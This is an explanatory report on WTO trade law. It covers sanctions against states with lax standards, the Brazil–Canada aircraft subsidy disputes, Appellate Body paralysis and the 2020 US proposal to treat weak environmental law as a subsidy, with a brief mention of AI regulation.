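# Trade sanctions against states with lax standards, and whether reciprocity conditions apply to AI safety regimes

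## What trade law lets one state do about another's policies

Trade sanctions are tariffs, import bans and similar restrictions that a government places on another country's goods because of something that country's government does or fails to do. Some respond to a payment, such as an export subsidy, which is government support given on condition that the goods are exported. Others respond to lax standards, meaning laws or enforcement that protect workers, the environment or the public less than the complaining state thinks necessary. World trade law gives a state well-established remedies when a foreign export subsidy harms its industry, but very few when it objects to weak labour or pollution law across another country's whole economy.

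Any state can pay a subsidy or relax its laws, including the state that imposes the sanction, so it is not obvious what makes a sanction for doing so fair. Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same difficulty, because they would block imports from countries with weak AI rules.

Most of the relevant law belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members. The core of that law is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 countries signed in 1947 as a temporary measure until a broader International Trade Organization could take over. That organization was never created, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Law* (2012), and the GATT operated on its own until the WTO absorbed it in 1995.

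### One car, three obligations

Each WTO member keeps a schedule that lists, product by product, the highest tariff it has promised to charge. This maximum is called a tariff binding, and the member may charge less. If Türkiye had bound its tariff on electric cars at 20 percent (an invented figure), it could charge 10 percent on a car shipped from China this year and 20 percent the next, but charging 50 percent would break its promise unless one of the exceptions described below applied.

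Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I of the GATT, a member that gives an advantage to a product from one country must give it, immediately and unconditionally, to the like product from every other member. Customs unions and free-trade areas are a large permitted exception, but outside them a member cannot ordinarily charge a higher tariff on goods from one particular member. Türkiye departed from this rule in its tariffs on electric cars from China. In March 2023 it announced an extra 40 percent duty on them, which brought the total to 50 percent, while cars from most other countries paid 10 percent, according to *专家：WTO裁决对华汽车限制措施违规，土耳其或“一拖了之”* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

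Under the national treatment rule in Article III, a member may not tax or regulate imported goods, such as the car, more heavily than its own like goods. Sputnik also describes Turkish licensing rules that required importers of electric cars from countries without a trade agreement with Türkiye to have at least 20 authorised service stations across seven regions and a Turkish-language call centre with at least 40 staff. If domestic manufacturers could sell cars without such a network, they would have the kind of advantage that Article III prohibits.

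China complained to the WTO in October 2024. On 28 July 2026 a panel, the group of experts that hears a dispute, found the additional duties inconsistent with WTO rules (Hürriyet Daily News, *WTO sides with China over Türkiye in electric car trade case*, 2026). China's commerce ministry claims that the Turkish measures break all three obligations (Xinhua, *China welcomes WTO ruling against Türkiye's vehicle restrictions*, 2026). The Turkish trade ministry disputes some of the findings and says the report is not final (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye disputes WTO panel findings on auto import measures*, 2026).

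How trade law treats complaints about lax standards depends largely on the words "like" and "unconditionally". The Congressional Research Service explains that panels decide whether two products are "like" by comparing their characteristics, end uses, tariff classification and consumers' tastes. Two cars can match on all four even if one was made in a factory with locked fire exits. An advantage is not unconditional if a country must adopt a specified policy to get it.

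The early precedent is a 1952 GATT panel report on Belgian family allowances. Belgium put a levy on foreign goods that its public bodies bought, but exempted goods from countries whose family-allowance systems it thought adequate. Norway and Denmark complained, and the panel found the exemption inconsistent with Article I. Tokas (2024), in *The concept of the level playing field in International Economic Law*, takes the ruling to mean that any condition about regulatory standards breaches the article. That is probably too broad for present law. Later panels have disagreed about what "unconditionally" means, and the Congressional Research Service concludes from their decisions that a condition may be lawful if it does not discriminate by origin, either on its face or in practice. The requirement not to discriminate in practice is hard to meet. Canada once exempted car imports from duty if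 the manufacturer met certain requirements, none of which mentioned a foreign country. It still lost the case against it, because the structure of the car industry meant that the benefit went to some countries' cars and not others'.

The WTO agreements set no minimum level of labour or environmental protection, as Tokas points out. They mostly restrict what members may do, prohibiting discrimination, quotas and tariffs above bound rates, but they also impose a few duties to regulate, notably on intellectual property. Traditional trade theory treated lax regulation as part of a country's comparative advantage, along with its natural resources and workforce. A trading partner could not claim a breach just because a government imposed few requirements on its factories.

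### Three lawful responses

A government that objects to another's policies can lawfully respond with a countervailing duty, retaliation that the WTO authorises after a dispute, or a trade restriction that falls under one of the GATT's general exceptions.

A countervailing duty is an extra import duty that offsets a foreign subsidy. The United States put one on sugar in 1890, when several European governments were paying bounties on sugar exports, and in 1897 Congress extended it to all goods and set the amount at the net value of the bounty, as Casey and Wong recount in *Trade Remedies* (2021). A state can impose one without the WTO's permission, but its own officials must investigate and establish that a government or public body made a financial contribution that conferred a benefit, that the subsidy is specific, and that the subsidised imports are causing or threatening material injury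 to the domestic industry. The duty may not exceed the subsidy.

A subsidy is specific if only certain firms, industries or regions can get it, and export subsidies automatically count as specific. Casey and Wong explain that the test is meant to exempt common public spending such as roads and schools. It also makes it harder to treat economy-wide laxity (lax standards for all or most of a country's industries) as a subsidy, as the United States proposed in 2020 for weak environmental law. Most economists think countervailing duties are inefficient, and many suspect that protectionism is the usual motive. Some defend them because they make threatened industries more willing to accept freer trade.

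Retaliation, by contrast, ordinarily starts from a breach. The complaining state asks for consultations and, if they fail, for a panel. If the panel finds a breach and the WTO's members adopt its report, the losing state has a reasonable period in which to comply. The winner must wait until that period ends before asking for authority to suspend concessions, which usually means raising tariffs on some of the loser's goods. An arbitrator can set the amount, which must match the trade damage, and the authority is temporary. Lawyers call such a step a countermeasure, meaning an act that would otherwise be unlawful but that the law permits as a response to another state's breach.

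The European Union won a ruling that US anti-dumping and countervailing duties on ripe olives from Spain broke WTO rules, but the United States did not comply. In October 2025 an arbitrator set the permissible countermeasures at US$13.64 million a year, according to Kanth (2025), in *WTO*, a dispatch for the Third World Network. WTO members authorised the EU to impose them that December, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, a WTO summary on the site of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics. A state that imposes a countervailing duty on weak grounds can therefore become the target of countermeasures itself.

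Lax standards are seldom a breach of trade law. Where the agreements set no minimum for wages or emissions, a country does not breach them by falling below its neighbour's minimum. Some trade agreements outside the WTO do contain labour and environmental duties, and the United States once took Guatemala to arbitration under one of them.

The general exceptions in Article XX of the GATT allow a member to depart from its other obligations for listed purposes, including protecting public morals, protecting human, animal or plant life or health, conserving exhaustible natural resources, and excluding goods made by prison labour. They work as a defence. If another member challenges a trade restriction, the importing state must show that the measure serves a listed purpose closely enough, and that it does not apply the measure as a disguised restriction on trade or in a way that discriminates arbitrarily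 between countries in the same situation. It need not prove a subsidy, an injured industry or any breach by the exporting state. Article XX is therefore the natural defence for a process standard, which regulates how a good is made rather than the good's characteristics on arrival. The disputes over shrimp and sea turtles tested how far this defence reaches.

### Dispute settlement in late 2026

Authorised retaliation depends on a final ruling, and since December 2019 a losing party has been able to prevent one. Appeals from panels go to the Appellate Body, which should have seven members, three of whom hear each case. The United States blocked new appointments as terms ran out. *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI), reports that only one member remained by December 2019, too few to hear a case, and that there has been none since late 2020. WTO members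 cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so an appeal to the empty body, which trade lawyers call an appeal into the void, blocks its adoption for as long as the body stays empty.

Jorge Castro, who directs the WTO's legal affairs division, counted 25 such appeals, including four in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). The United States itself made one on 24 February 2026, against a panel ruling that went against tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, and that day blocked a proposal to fill the vacancies for the 95th time, according to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*. The European Union could obtain authority to retaliate over olives only because the United States had let the olive ruling stand.

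By 24 November 2026, 102 proposals had been blocked, and Colombia was presenting the text on behalf of 132 members. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States objects that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that are not in the agreements; it says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the US government presents this as a matter of sovereignty, because the country would otherwise be subject to rules that Congress had not approved.

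Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system no longer functions. Members have brought 55 new cases since the paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), although she concedes in the same interview that an appealed judgment "goes into the void". To avoid this, some members have agreed to send appeals between them to arbitrators under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). In March 2026 it had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* (2026), a WTO release. China, Brazil and the European Union belong to it, but the United States does not.

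Brazil's case against the United States is a fair test of the remedies other states still have. In July 2026 the United States imposed additional duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on Brazilian goods under Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government answer foreign practices it considers unfair. The 12.5 percent duty followed an investigation into forced labour. At the November meeting of the WTO's dispute settlement body, the United States refused Brazil's request for a panel. A respondent can do that only once, so a second request on 17 December would succeed automatically, according to Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026). But if Brazil then won, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and Brazil would have no authority to retaliate.

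Governments can still use an unadopted panel report in negotiations. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked for more time before the members consider the report on electric cars, and the new date is also 17 December. Sun Mengqi, a doctoral researcher at Durham University, told Sputnik that Türkiye is unlikely to comply soon and that the two governments will more likely agree on a package that includes industrial cooperation.

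WTO dispute settlement does not look close to being repaired. No movement on reforming it has been reported since December 2024, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), and a ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on WTO reform in general. The wider talks are now meant to produce some kind of result in 2028. Peter Ungphakorn, in Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026), doubts that delegates can do much more than keep talking until the politics change.

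The paralysis affects the three responses differently. An importing state can, on its own authority, impose a countervailing duty or restrict imports and claim a general exception, and it is now less likely to face a final ruling against it. The paralysis hinders WTO-authorized retaliation most, because the target can block the ruling that authorization requires. States with large markets benefit, since they can act first and leave the other side to litigate.

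### Three complaints about lax standards

People who want to punish a country for lax standards may have quite different grievances in mind, and they often run them together.

One grievance is about price. A car maker that can vent its paint fumes untreated will undercut one that has to filter them. This harms competing firms and workers in the importing country, and the obvious remedy would be a duty equal to the cost saved. The grievance doesn't arise if the cars aren't exported or if nobody in the importing country makes cars. People who call for a "level playing field" usually mean this grievance. Tokas applies the phrase to trade measures meant to impose the same or an equivalent regulatory burden on producers in different countries. Of the three lawful responses, only the countervailing duty is designed to offset a price advantage, and a state can impose it only if there is a subsidy.

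Harm across borders is a separate matter, because it occurs whether or not the car is cheap or exported. If the factory's power station adds to global warming, or its waste reaches a shared river, people abroad suffer harm that the price of the car does not reflect. A tariff addresses this harm poorly because it does not reduce the pollution from making cars that stay in the country.

Another objection is that a practice is wrong in itself. Many people would refuse a car made with forced labour even if it cost more than its rivals and its production harmed no one abroad. They may want to end the practice or only to avoid taking part in it. An import ban achieves the second aim even if the practice continues, which is one reason it is hard to say whether such a ban has worked.

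A single lax law can provoke all three complaints, and a government is entitled to make more than one. Problems arise when it uses one complaint to justify a sanction but designs the sanction around another. If it defends a ban on moral grounds but the ban covers only goods that its own industry also makes, the real complaint is probably about price.

### Four conditions of reciprocity

A sanctioned country often replies that the sanctioning country does the same thing, could do it, or tolerates it in friendly countries. Four conditions help sort these replies. Their labels are this report's own, and no WTO agreement sets out the four as a list. Suppose, for example, that Türkiye put an extra tariff on cars from every country whose law allows factory shifts of more than twelve hours.

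Equal availability means that every state is legally and practically able to adopt the measure complained of. Any legislature can permit a fourteen-hour shift, so the condition holds in the example. It is less likely to hold for subsidies, because a state without money gains little from a right to subsidise. Legal rules can also make availability unequal. Tokas recounts developing countries' long-standing complaint that rich countries built up their farming with subsidies and protection, and that trade rules then stopped poorer countries from subsidising to catch up.

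Own compliance means that the state imposing the sanction meets the standard it enforces. Türkiye would fail this condition if its own car plants ran fourteen-hour shifts, and a law against such shifts would not be enough if inspectors did not enforce it.

Like treatment means that the sanctioning state gives the same treatment to states that behave alike. A sanction can meet this standard and still break the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I, which compares goods rather than the conduct of governments. Under Article I, like cars must face the same tariff regardless of the shift laws in the countries that made them. Like treatment allows a higher tariff on one country's cars if cars from every other country with the same shift law face it too.

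Release means that the sanction ends when the target complies, as WTO rules require of authorised retaliation. The condition is not satisfied if the sanctioning state never names a standard that the target could meet, or keeps the tariff after the target has met it.

Trade negotiators use "reciprocity" in an older sense, to mean a balance of concessions. One government lowers its ceiling on car tariffs, another lowers its ceiling on textile tariffs, and each judges whether it got as much as it gave. Tokas describes this balance as the traditional concern of the multilateral system, in contrast to a level playing field. The United States meant something close to this in November 2026, when it offered to work with Brazil towards "greater fairness and reciprocity" in their trade, according to the WTO summary. Two states can strike a balanced tariff bargain while both neglect their factory inspections,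 and a state could meet all four conditions while keeping the highest car tariff in the world.

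## Export subsidies when both sides pay them: Brazil and Canada on aircraft

Embraer of Brazil and Bombardier of Canada were the main rivals in regional jets, the small airliners that fly short routes. Between 1996 and 2003 their governments fought at the WTO over the subsidies that helped sell these jets. Canada challenged Brazil's subsidies in dispute DS46, and Brazil challenged Canada's in DS70 and DS222. Each government proved that the other was paying export subsidies and won the right to retaliate.

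A countervailing duty would not have helped Brazil or Canada. The buyers in DS222 were two American airlines, Air Wisconsin and Comair, and a Spanish one, Air Nostrum, so Canada's subsidised jets never entered Brazil. The United States could have put a duty on the jets, but that would have raised costs for its own airlines. Brazil and Canada therefore had to rely on retaliating against each other's goods.

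### How cheap credit sells a jet

An airline borrows most of the price of a jet, so a lower interest rate works like a discount. Brazil lowered the rate through PROEX, an export financing programme that paid part of the interest on an airline's loan. The payments equalled 3.8 percentage points of interest on some sales and 2.5 on others, made in 30 half-yearly instalments over 15 years, according to the arbitrators' award in DS46, WTO's *Brazil* (2000).

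Suppose an airline borrows $15 million from a bank at 8 percent and repays $500,000 of the principal every six months for 15 years. The first half-year's interest is $600,000. With PROEX at 3.8 points, Brazil pays $285,000 of that interest and the airline pays $315,000, as if its rate were 4.2 percent. Brazil's payments shrink as the airline repays the loan, reaching $9,500 in the last half-year, and total about $4.4 million. If the airline discounts future savings at 6 percent a year, those payments are worth about $3.3 million at the start of the loan. Embraer would have had to cut its price by that much to make the same offer without the subsidy. With PROEX at 2.5 points, the price cut would be about $2.2 million.

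The airline received only part of this because Brazil financed the payments with bonds in its own currency, and the banks that handled them took a large commission for the risk.

Canada lent money to airlines directly, through its Export Development Corporation (EDC). If EDC lent the same $15 million at 4.2 percent while banks charged 8, the airline would save the same $285,000 in the first half-year. Some of these loans, including the Air Wisconsin loan, came from the Canada Account, which the government reserved for deals in the national interest. According to WTO's *Canada* (2003), the arbitrator in DS222 valued the subsidy in the Air Wisconsin loan at US$3,277,735 per jet, or nearly 15 percent of the US$22.4 million price.

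### The rulings

WTO members adopted rulings against both countries on 20 August 1999. In DS46, the panel had found that Brazil's PROEX payments on exported jets were subsidies conditional on export. In DS70, Canada lost over Canada Account loans and aid from Technology Partnerships Canada, a federal fund for industrial research. Canada later changed the fund's rules, according to Research Money's *WTO rules against Canada in aircraft dispute*.

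Brazil had 90 days to withdraw its subsidy. It revised PROEX but kept issuing bonds for jets ordered under the old terms, because it had promised the money. In July 2000 the Appellate Body held that Brazil had not complied. The arbitrators then rejected these contracts as a defence, since a state cannot use obligations under its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. They allowed Canada to retaliate against C$344.2 million of trade a year, about half of the C$700 million it had requested. Brazil revised PROEX again, and in 2001 another panel declined to find the new version unlawful in itself.

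By then Canada was subsidising a new sale. In April 2001 Bombardier announced an Air Wisconsin order for 51 jets, with 24 more on conditional order and options on another 75, and in May EDC offered the airline a loan. The DS222 panel found that Canada had given prohibited subsidies in its deals with Air Wisconsin, Air Nostrum and Comair. It did not condemn the lending programmes themselves, because they allowed officials to subsidise exports but did not require them to. Canada had until 20 May 2002 to withdraw the subsidy but, like Brazil, chose to honour its contract. Brazil asked for US$3.36 billion in countermeasures, and in February 2003 the arbitrator allowed US$247,797,000.

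### The matching defence

Canada accepted that Brazil could retaliate over the Air Wisconsin deal, but argued for a smaller sum because it had only matched an offer from Embraer. Embraer had offered the airline below-market financing, and Canada said it had credible evidence that Brazil would support that offer with illegal PROEX payments. Canada argued that Brazil was about to upset the balance of rights between the two countries and that it had acted to preserve that balance. It contrasted its single deal with a Brazilian programme that covered 1,118 aircraft, and asked the arbitrator to set the retaliation at half the value of the subsidy.

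The argument also had a legal basis. An annex to the WTO's Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures (the SCM Agreement) lists examples of export subsidies. Item (k) exempts export credits that follow the interest rate provisions of an arrangement among members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. That arrangement lets a government match another government's terms. Canada said it had believed in good faith that item (k) therefore covered matching.

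A panel had already rejected this reading in May 2000, when it examined whether Canada had complied with the DS70 ruling. The panel considered that the matching clause was not one of the "interest rate provisions" that item (k) protects. Canada did not appeal, and dismissed the passage as an aside because the panel had no matched sale before it. DS222 did involve a matched sale, and Canada lost again.

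The facts partly supported Canada, since the DS222 panel found that Embraer's offer was not on market terms. The arbitrator still refused any reduction. A subsidy offered in response to a threatened subsidy is still an export subsidy, and the ban is meant to end such subsidies on all sides. Canada had also acted without WTO authority, which the arbitrator would not excuse "even if Brazil was at the origin of the subsidy competition". As for good faith, Canada knew what the panel had said in 2000. Most governments that lose a case probably believed they were within the rules, so a reduction for good faith would apply almost every time.

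The procedural point is the strongest of these. A government that matches a rival's subsidy decides for itself whether the rival has cheated and by how much, and the rival can do the same. Brazil did this when it described PROEX as a way to offset Canada's unfair advantage in export finance. If matching were a defence, both governments could have gone on paying subsidies indefinitely, each citing the other's as justification.

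Canada had a fair complaint about the alternative, retaliatory tariffs. It already had authority to retaliate over PROEX when it made the Air Wisconsin offer, but a higher tariff on Brazilian goods would not have won Bombardier the order. Matching a subsidy lawfully may be possible. In the 2000 arbitration, Brazil agreed that Canada could have asked the WTO for permission to pay a counter-subsidy, and Canada said it had several reasons for not asking. The arbitrators noted that a counter-subsidy can also hurt manufacturers in countries that have done nothing wrong.

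### How much retaliation is appropriate

Retaliation usually has to match the trade damage, but the SCM Agreement allows "appropriate countermeasures" against prohibited subsidies. A footnote rules out countermeasures that are disproportionate "in light of the fact that" these subsidies are prohibited. The arbitrators in the aircraft cases had to decide what sum of money met that standard.

In 2000 Canada wanted its countermeasures to be based on the whole subsidy, while Brazil wanted to count only the sales that Canada had lost. Brazil claimed that Bombardier could have won 44 of the 942 jets that Embraer had yet to deliver, or eight a year. The WTO arbitrators sided with Canada on the method. They reasoned that the SCM Agreement requires a government to withdraw an export subsidy without delay, regardless of who is harmed, so a countermeasure is appropriate if it induces withdrawal. If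 a subsidy takes little trade from the complainant, retaliation limited to that loss might not persuade the other government to withdraw it. The arbitrators therefore projected PROEX payments on all the subsidised jets that Embraer would deliver from 2000 to 2005, including models that did not compete with Bombardier's. The total was US$1.4 billion, which they divided by six to get an annual figure and converted into Canadian dollars.

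The same words were at issue in a larger case in 2002. The United States gave special tax treatment to "foreign sales corporations", foreign affiliates through which American companies sold their exports. About 6,000 companies benefited, and Boeing alone saved an estimated $130 million in 1998, according to the lawyer Keith Martin. The European Communities (EC), as the European Union was then called at the WTO, won its case against this tax break and then against the law that replaced it. It sought countermeasures of $4.043 billion a year. In its submission, which USTR published, the United States called the sum "punitive" and argued that the EC was entitled to far less.

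The arbitrator allowed the full amount. The SCM Agreement ties retaliation to "adverse effects" for subsidies that are lawful unless they cause harm, but that phrase does not appear in its article on prohibited subsidies. The arbitrator inferred that a complainant may respond to the gravity of the breach as well as to its own losses, and that it has some latitude because the breach is serious. It added that this was not a "blank cheque" and did not permit manifestly punitive measures.

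The EC could therefore retaliate up to the full amount of a subsidy, even though exporters in other countries had presumably lost sales too. If each of their governments also claimed the full amount, the combined retaliation would far exceed the subsidy. The 2000 arbitrators had foreseen this problem and suggested dividing the amount among complainants in proportion to their trade.

By the time of DS222, Brazil and Canada had swapped positions. Brazil now wanted retaliation measured by lost sales and claimed the value of the jets Bombardier had yet to deliver to Air Wisconsin, while Canada wanted to count only the subsidy. The WTO arbitrator held that Brazil could propose a different method from the one Canada had used, but found that Brazil's method did not support the amount it claimed. Air Wisconsin had already received 12 jets by the deadline for withdrawing the subsidy, and Bombardier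 would have worked to keep the contract, so withdrawing the subsidy then would not have given Embraer the rest of the order. The amount Brazil claimed was also three to six times its annual imports from Canada.

That reasoning leaves a gap, as the arbitrator partly acknowledged, because a subsidy does its damage when it wins the contract, and withdrawing it later may change nothing. Brazil warned of "hit and run" subsidies, in which a government wins a sale, loses the case and accepts a modest penalty. The arbitrator declined to increase the penalty to deter future subsidies, because the panel had ruled against particular loans, not the programmes behind them. It left open whether repeated breaches might justify a larger one.

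To reach the final figure, the arbitrator started with US$3,277,735 for each of 63 undelivered jets, or about US$206.5 million. It then added 20 percent because Canada had said it did not intend to withdraw the subsidy. The arbitrator conceded that no formula could produce that percentage and that the increase might look symbolic.

| Arbitration | Requested | Allowed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada against Brazil, 2000 | C$700 million a year | C$344.2 million a year | Projected subsidy on 1,118 jets, averaged over six years |
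| EC against the United States, 2002 | US$4.043 billion a year | US$4.043 billion a year | Value of the tax subsidy |
| Brazil against Canada, 2003 | US$3.36 billion | US$247.8 million in total | Subsidy on 63 jets, plus 20 percent |

Bown and Ruta (2008), in *The Economics of Permissible WTO Retaliation*, compared the first ten WTO arbitrations with a benchmark from economic theory. Under that benchmark, the complainant cuts its imports by as much as the breach reduced its exports, so the two countries' trade stays in balance. Arbitrators came close to it in cases about import quotas but used other methods in export subsidy cases.

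### Why ban a practice that makes goods cheaper?

By the arbitrator's figures, Canadian taxpayers were about to give Air Wisconsin, an American airline, about US$206 million. It is odd to treat this as a wrong against foreigners, since the airline gained and its passengers may have gained too.

Barcelo (1980), in *Subsidies, Countervailing Duties and Antidumping After the Tokyo Round*, took this objection seriously when writing about the rules that preceded the SCM Agreement. He argued that the waste from an export subsidy falls mainly on the country that pays it. He found little justification for countervailing duties against cheap imports, which he thought were largely protectionist. He had more sympathy for an exporting country that loses customers in a third country because a rival's government subsidized the sale. Embraer and Bombardier both had this complaint, Embraer over Air Wisconsin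 and Bombardier over PROEX.

Barcelo also explained why the rules treat export subsidies more harshly than domestic ones. A government may subsidise all production of a good for a sound reason, such as securing its oil supply or supporting a poor region. It is much harder to find a public purpose that requires the good to leave the country. An export subsidy is in effect a negative tariff. It moves resources into the favoured industry and lets foreigners buy for less than customers at home. It can also offset a tariff that the importing country lawfully charges. He allowed a few exceptions, including temporary help for a new export industry whose first firm bears the cost of opening a market that others can then enter without that cost.

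A ban on export subsidies also helps a government refuse its own exporters. Bombardier and Embraer each had good reason to ask for support, while the taxpayers who would fund it were numerous and unorganised. Neither government wanted to stop alone and lose sales, but when both paid, much of the effect on sales cancelled out and the airlines kept the money. Brazil and Canada could therefore both gain from a rule that bound them equally. Airlines would lose, so someone who cared only about buyers would have good reason to oppose the ban. It is easier to defend as a bargain among exporting countries than as protection for importing ones.

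### The aircraft disputes and the four conditions

Equal availability broadly holds between Brazil and Canada. The ban on export subsidies applied to both, and both had shown that they could pay them. But they could not pay on equal terms, because banks charged Brazil heavily to turn its bonds into help for an airline, while Canada could simply lend. A poorer country with an aircraft maker might not have been able to compete with either.

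Neither country met the condition that a complainant follow the rules itself. Canada obtained the right to retaliate over Brazil's PROEX subsidies in December 2000 and made its unlawful offer to Air Wisconsin five months later. Brazil won its case over that offer, although Embraer's own bid had not been on market terms. WTO law does not require a complainant to have complied itself, but Brazil's conduct affected the size of its remedy. The arbitrator thought it inappropriate to compensate Embraer for losing a contract it had tried to win with a below-market offer.

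WTO panels and arbitrators treated the two countries largely but not entirely alike. Panels applied the same prohibition to both, and the arbitrator in DS222 checked its result against the earlier award. But it added 20 percent because Canada refused to withdraw its subsidy, although Brazil had faced no increase after taking the same position on its existing contracts. Brazil also imported less than Canada, which limited how it could use its victory. The arbitrator attributed this imbalance to the use of trade restrictions as the remedy, which favours countries that import a lot.

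The awards satisfy the release condition in law, because under both, retaliation must end once the subsidy does. Brazil amended its standing programme. But Canada could comply only by withdrawing support from jets that Bombardier had not yet delivered, and after the last delivery it would have nothing left to withdraw.

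## Weak environmental law treated as a subsidy: the United States proposal of 2020

Brazil and Canada fought over money that their governments had paid. On 17 December 2020 the United States proposed that WTO members also treat weak environmental laws as a subsidy, even if the government had paid nothing. The draft decision, *Advancing Sustainability Goals through Trade Rules to Level the Playing Field*, would have let an importing country charge a countervailing duty on, for example, steel from a country that allowed its mills to pour untreated waste into rivers.

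The proposal addressed the complaint about price. Article XX of the GATT does not cover that complaint, because its closed list of permitted purposes does not include addressing commercial harm from low environmental standards abroad, as Horn and Mavroidis (2008) explain in *The Permissible Reach of National Environmental Policies*. The remaining option was a countervailing duty, which requires a subsidy, so the United States proposed to classify weak environmental law as a subsidy.

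### The draft and its reasoning

The trade lawyer Simon Lester quotes the proposal's two operative paragraphs in *Countervailing Weak Environmental Protections*, on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog. Under the first, a government would be giving an actionable subsidy if it failed to "adopt, maintain, implement and effectively enforce" laws that kept environmental protection at or above "a threshold of fundamental standards". Unlike an export subsidy, an actionable subsidy is lawful as long as it does not harm other members' trade. The second would let an importing member charge a duty equal to the benefit if an industry "disproportionately benefits" from rules below the threshold.

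In the preamble, the United States argued that a mill gains when it does not have to prevent or clean up its pollution. It treated this saving as equivalent to a grant because the value of a subsidy, in its view, is what the industry receives, regardless of what the government spends. It expected the duties to encourage stronger laws and bring prices closer to the full cost of production, including environmental damage.

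The idea was about thirty years old. In 1991 Senator David Boren, promoting a bill called the International Pollution Deterrence Act, complained of the "unfair advantage" of countries that exploited the environment for economic gain. Cima and Mbengue recount this history in *Kind of Green* (2021) and add that an attempt to classify low standards as subsidies failed in the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. Developing countries called such sanctions "eco-imperialism". Legal scholars soon began writing about the idea, including the trade-law scholar Robert Hudec in *Differences in National Environmental Standards* (1996).

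*US, Japan & Brazil fail to secure support on market-oriented conditions* (Kanth, 2020) reports that Dennis Shea, the outgoing American ambassador, presented the 2020 draft to the WTO's General Council on the day the United States circulated it. Much of the reported argument at that meeting was about a separate statement on market economies, so it is unclear how many governments would have opposed the environmental draft. The United States wanted trade ministers to adopt the draft at a WTO conference, but they never did, and the WTO's definition of a subsidy has not changed.

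### Financial contribution

Lester asked whether the draft would override the three existing requirements of financial contribution, benefit and specificity. It would certainly have had to override the first. The SCM Agreement gives a closed list of financial contributions. A government makes one when it transfers money, for instance through a grant or loan, gives up revenue otherwise due, provides goods or services other than general infrastructure, or buys goods. It also makes one when it pays into a funding mechanism, or entrusts or directs a private body to do any of these things on its behalf. The agreement also recognises income or price support as an alternative.

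Some environmental favours fit the list. If a country taxes industrial waste but exempts its steel mills, it gives up revenue. If it hauls away the mills' waste for free, it provides a service. But a country that never taxed or limited the waste has given up no revenue that was due and provided no service, even if its mills save just as much.

The leading ruling on regulation as a subsidy came in a dispute between Canada and the United States over export restraints. If a government bans log exports, more logs stay in the country, their price falls, and local sawmills can make cheaper planks. The United States argued that such a ban could count as a subsidy to the sawmills, because a log producer that cannot export has little choice but to sell at home. It saw no real difference between forbidding exports and ordering producers to supply local buyers. Canada replied that the producer still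 had other choices, such as opening its own sawmill or leaving the business.

The WTO panel agreed with Canada on this point in *United States* (2001). It held that a government "entrusts or directs" a private body only through an explicit delegation or command, addressed to a particular party and concerning a particular task. A government does not do this merely by intervening in a market and changing what firms choose to do. The panel objected that the American test depended on how producers reacted to a measure rather than on what the government had done.

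To show where the American test would lead, the panel imagined a very high tariff on imported coal. Steelmakers would buy more coal from domestic mines. By the American reasoning, the government would have directed them to do so, and the tariff would be a subsidy to the mines. The example's economics are sound. Janow and Staiger explain in *US – Export Restraints* that a tariff has the same effect on prices as a tax on consumers of a good combined with an equal subsidy to its domestic producers. If economic effects defined a subsidy, every tariff that raised domestic prices would include a subsidy.

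The United States answered that the tests of benefit and specificity would filter out most ordinary regulation. The panel thought this would make the requirement of a financial contribution pointless. It also reviewed the negotiations, in which the United States had proposed in 1989 to count as a subsidy "any government action or combination of actions which confers a benefit". Nearly all the other participants wanted to require a financial contribution so that countries could not put duties on the benefits of any law they chose, and the final text included that requirement. The preamble of 2020 therefore revived a definition that the United States had failed to get into the agreement during the negotiations and had failed to persuade the panel to accept in 2001.

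Weak environmental law is even further from the list than an export ban. Under a ban on log exports, someone still supplies the sawmill with logs, whereas the people who live downstream of a steel mill supply it with nothing, and no government has directed them to supply anything.

### Later rulings on the same words

The Appellate Body later took a somewhat more flexible view in a dispute over memory chips. According to METI, it found it difficult to define in general which acts amount to entrusting or directing, but accepted that informal guidance from officials may qualify. The United States still rejects the 2001 test. In July 2024, it argued in USTR's *U.S. Third Party Submission* (2024) that entrusting or directing does not require an explicit delegation or command.

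It made that argument in a dispute between Indonesia and the European Union over biodiesel. The EU had charged duties of 8 to 18 percent on Indonesian biodiesel since 2019, alleging grants, tax benefits and cheap raw materials, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia urges EU to remove countervailing duty on biodiesel after WTO ruling* (2025). The European Commission found that Indonesia's export taxes and levies on crude palm oil, the raw material for biodiesel, together with its influence over the domestic price, had induced producers to sell at home. It concluded that Indonesia had in this way entrusted or directed them to supply biodiesel makers too cheaply.

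In August 2025 a panel of three former Appellate Body members found that the Commission's conclusion violated the SCM Agreement, as Kanth (2025) reports in *Indonesia secures largely favourable WTO ruling in biodiesel trade dispute*. The panel also rejected the Commission's classification of the measures as income or price support. It did not decide whether the alleged subsidies were specific.

The EU appealed that September, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel* (2025). Indonesia has not joined the interim appeal arrangement, as the Japanese lawyer 米谷 (2026) notes in *EU*, so this was another appeal to a WTO Appellate Body that cannot hear cases. In October 2025 the EU also lost a case over its subsidy findings on Indonesian stainless steel, according to World Trade Scanner's *EU Loses Case at WTO on Stainless Steel Subsidies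 by Indonesia*. Indonesia had objected to the EU holding it responsible for Chinese financial contributions.

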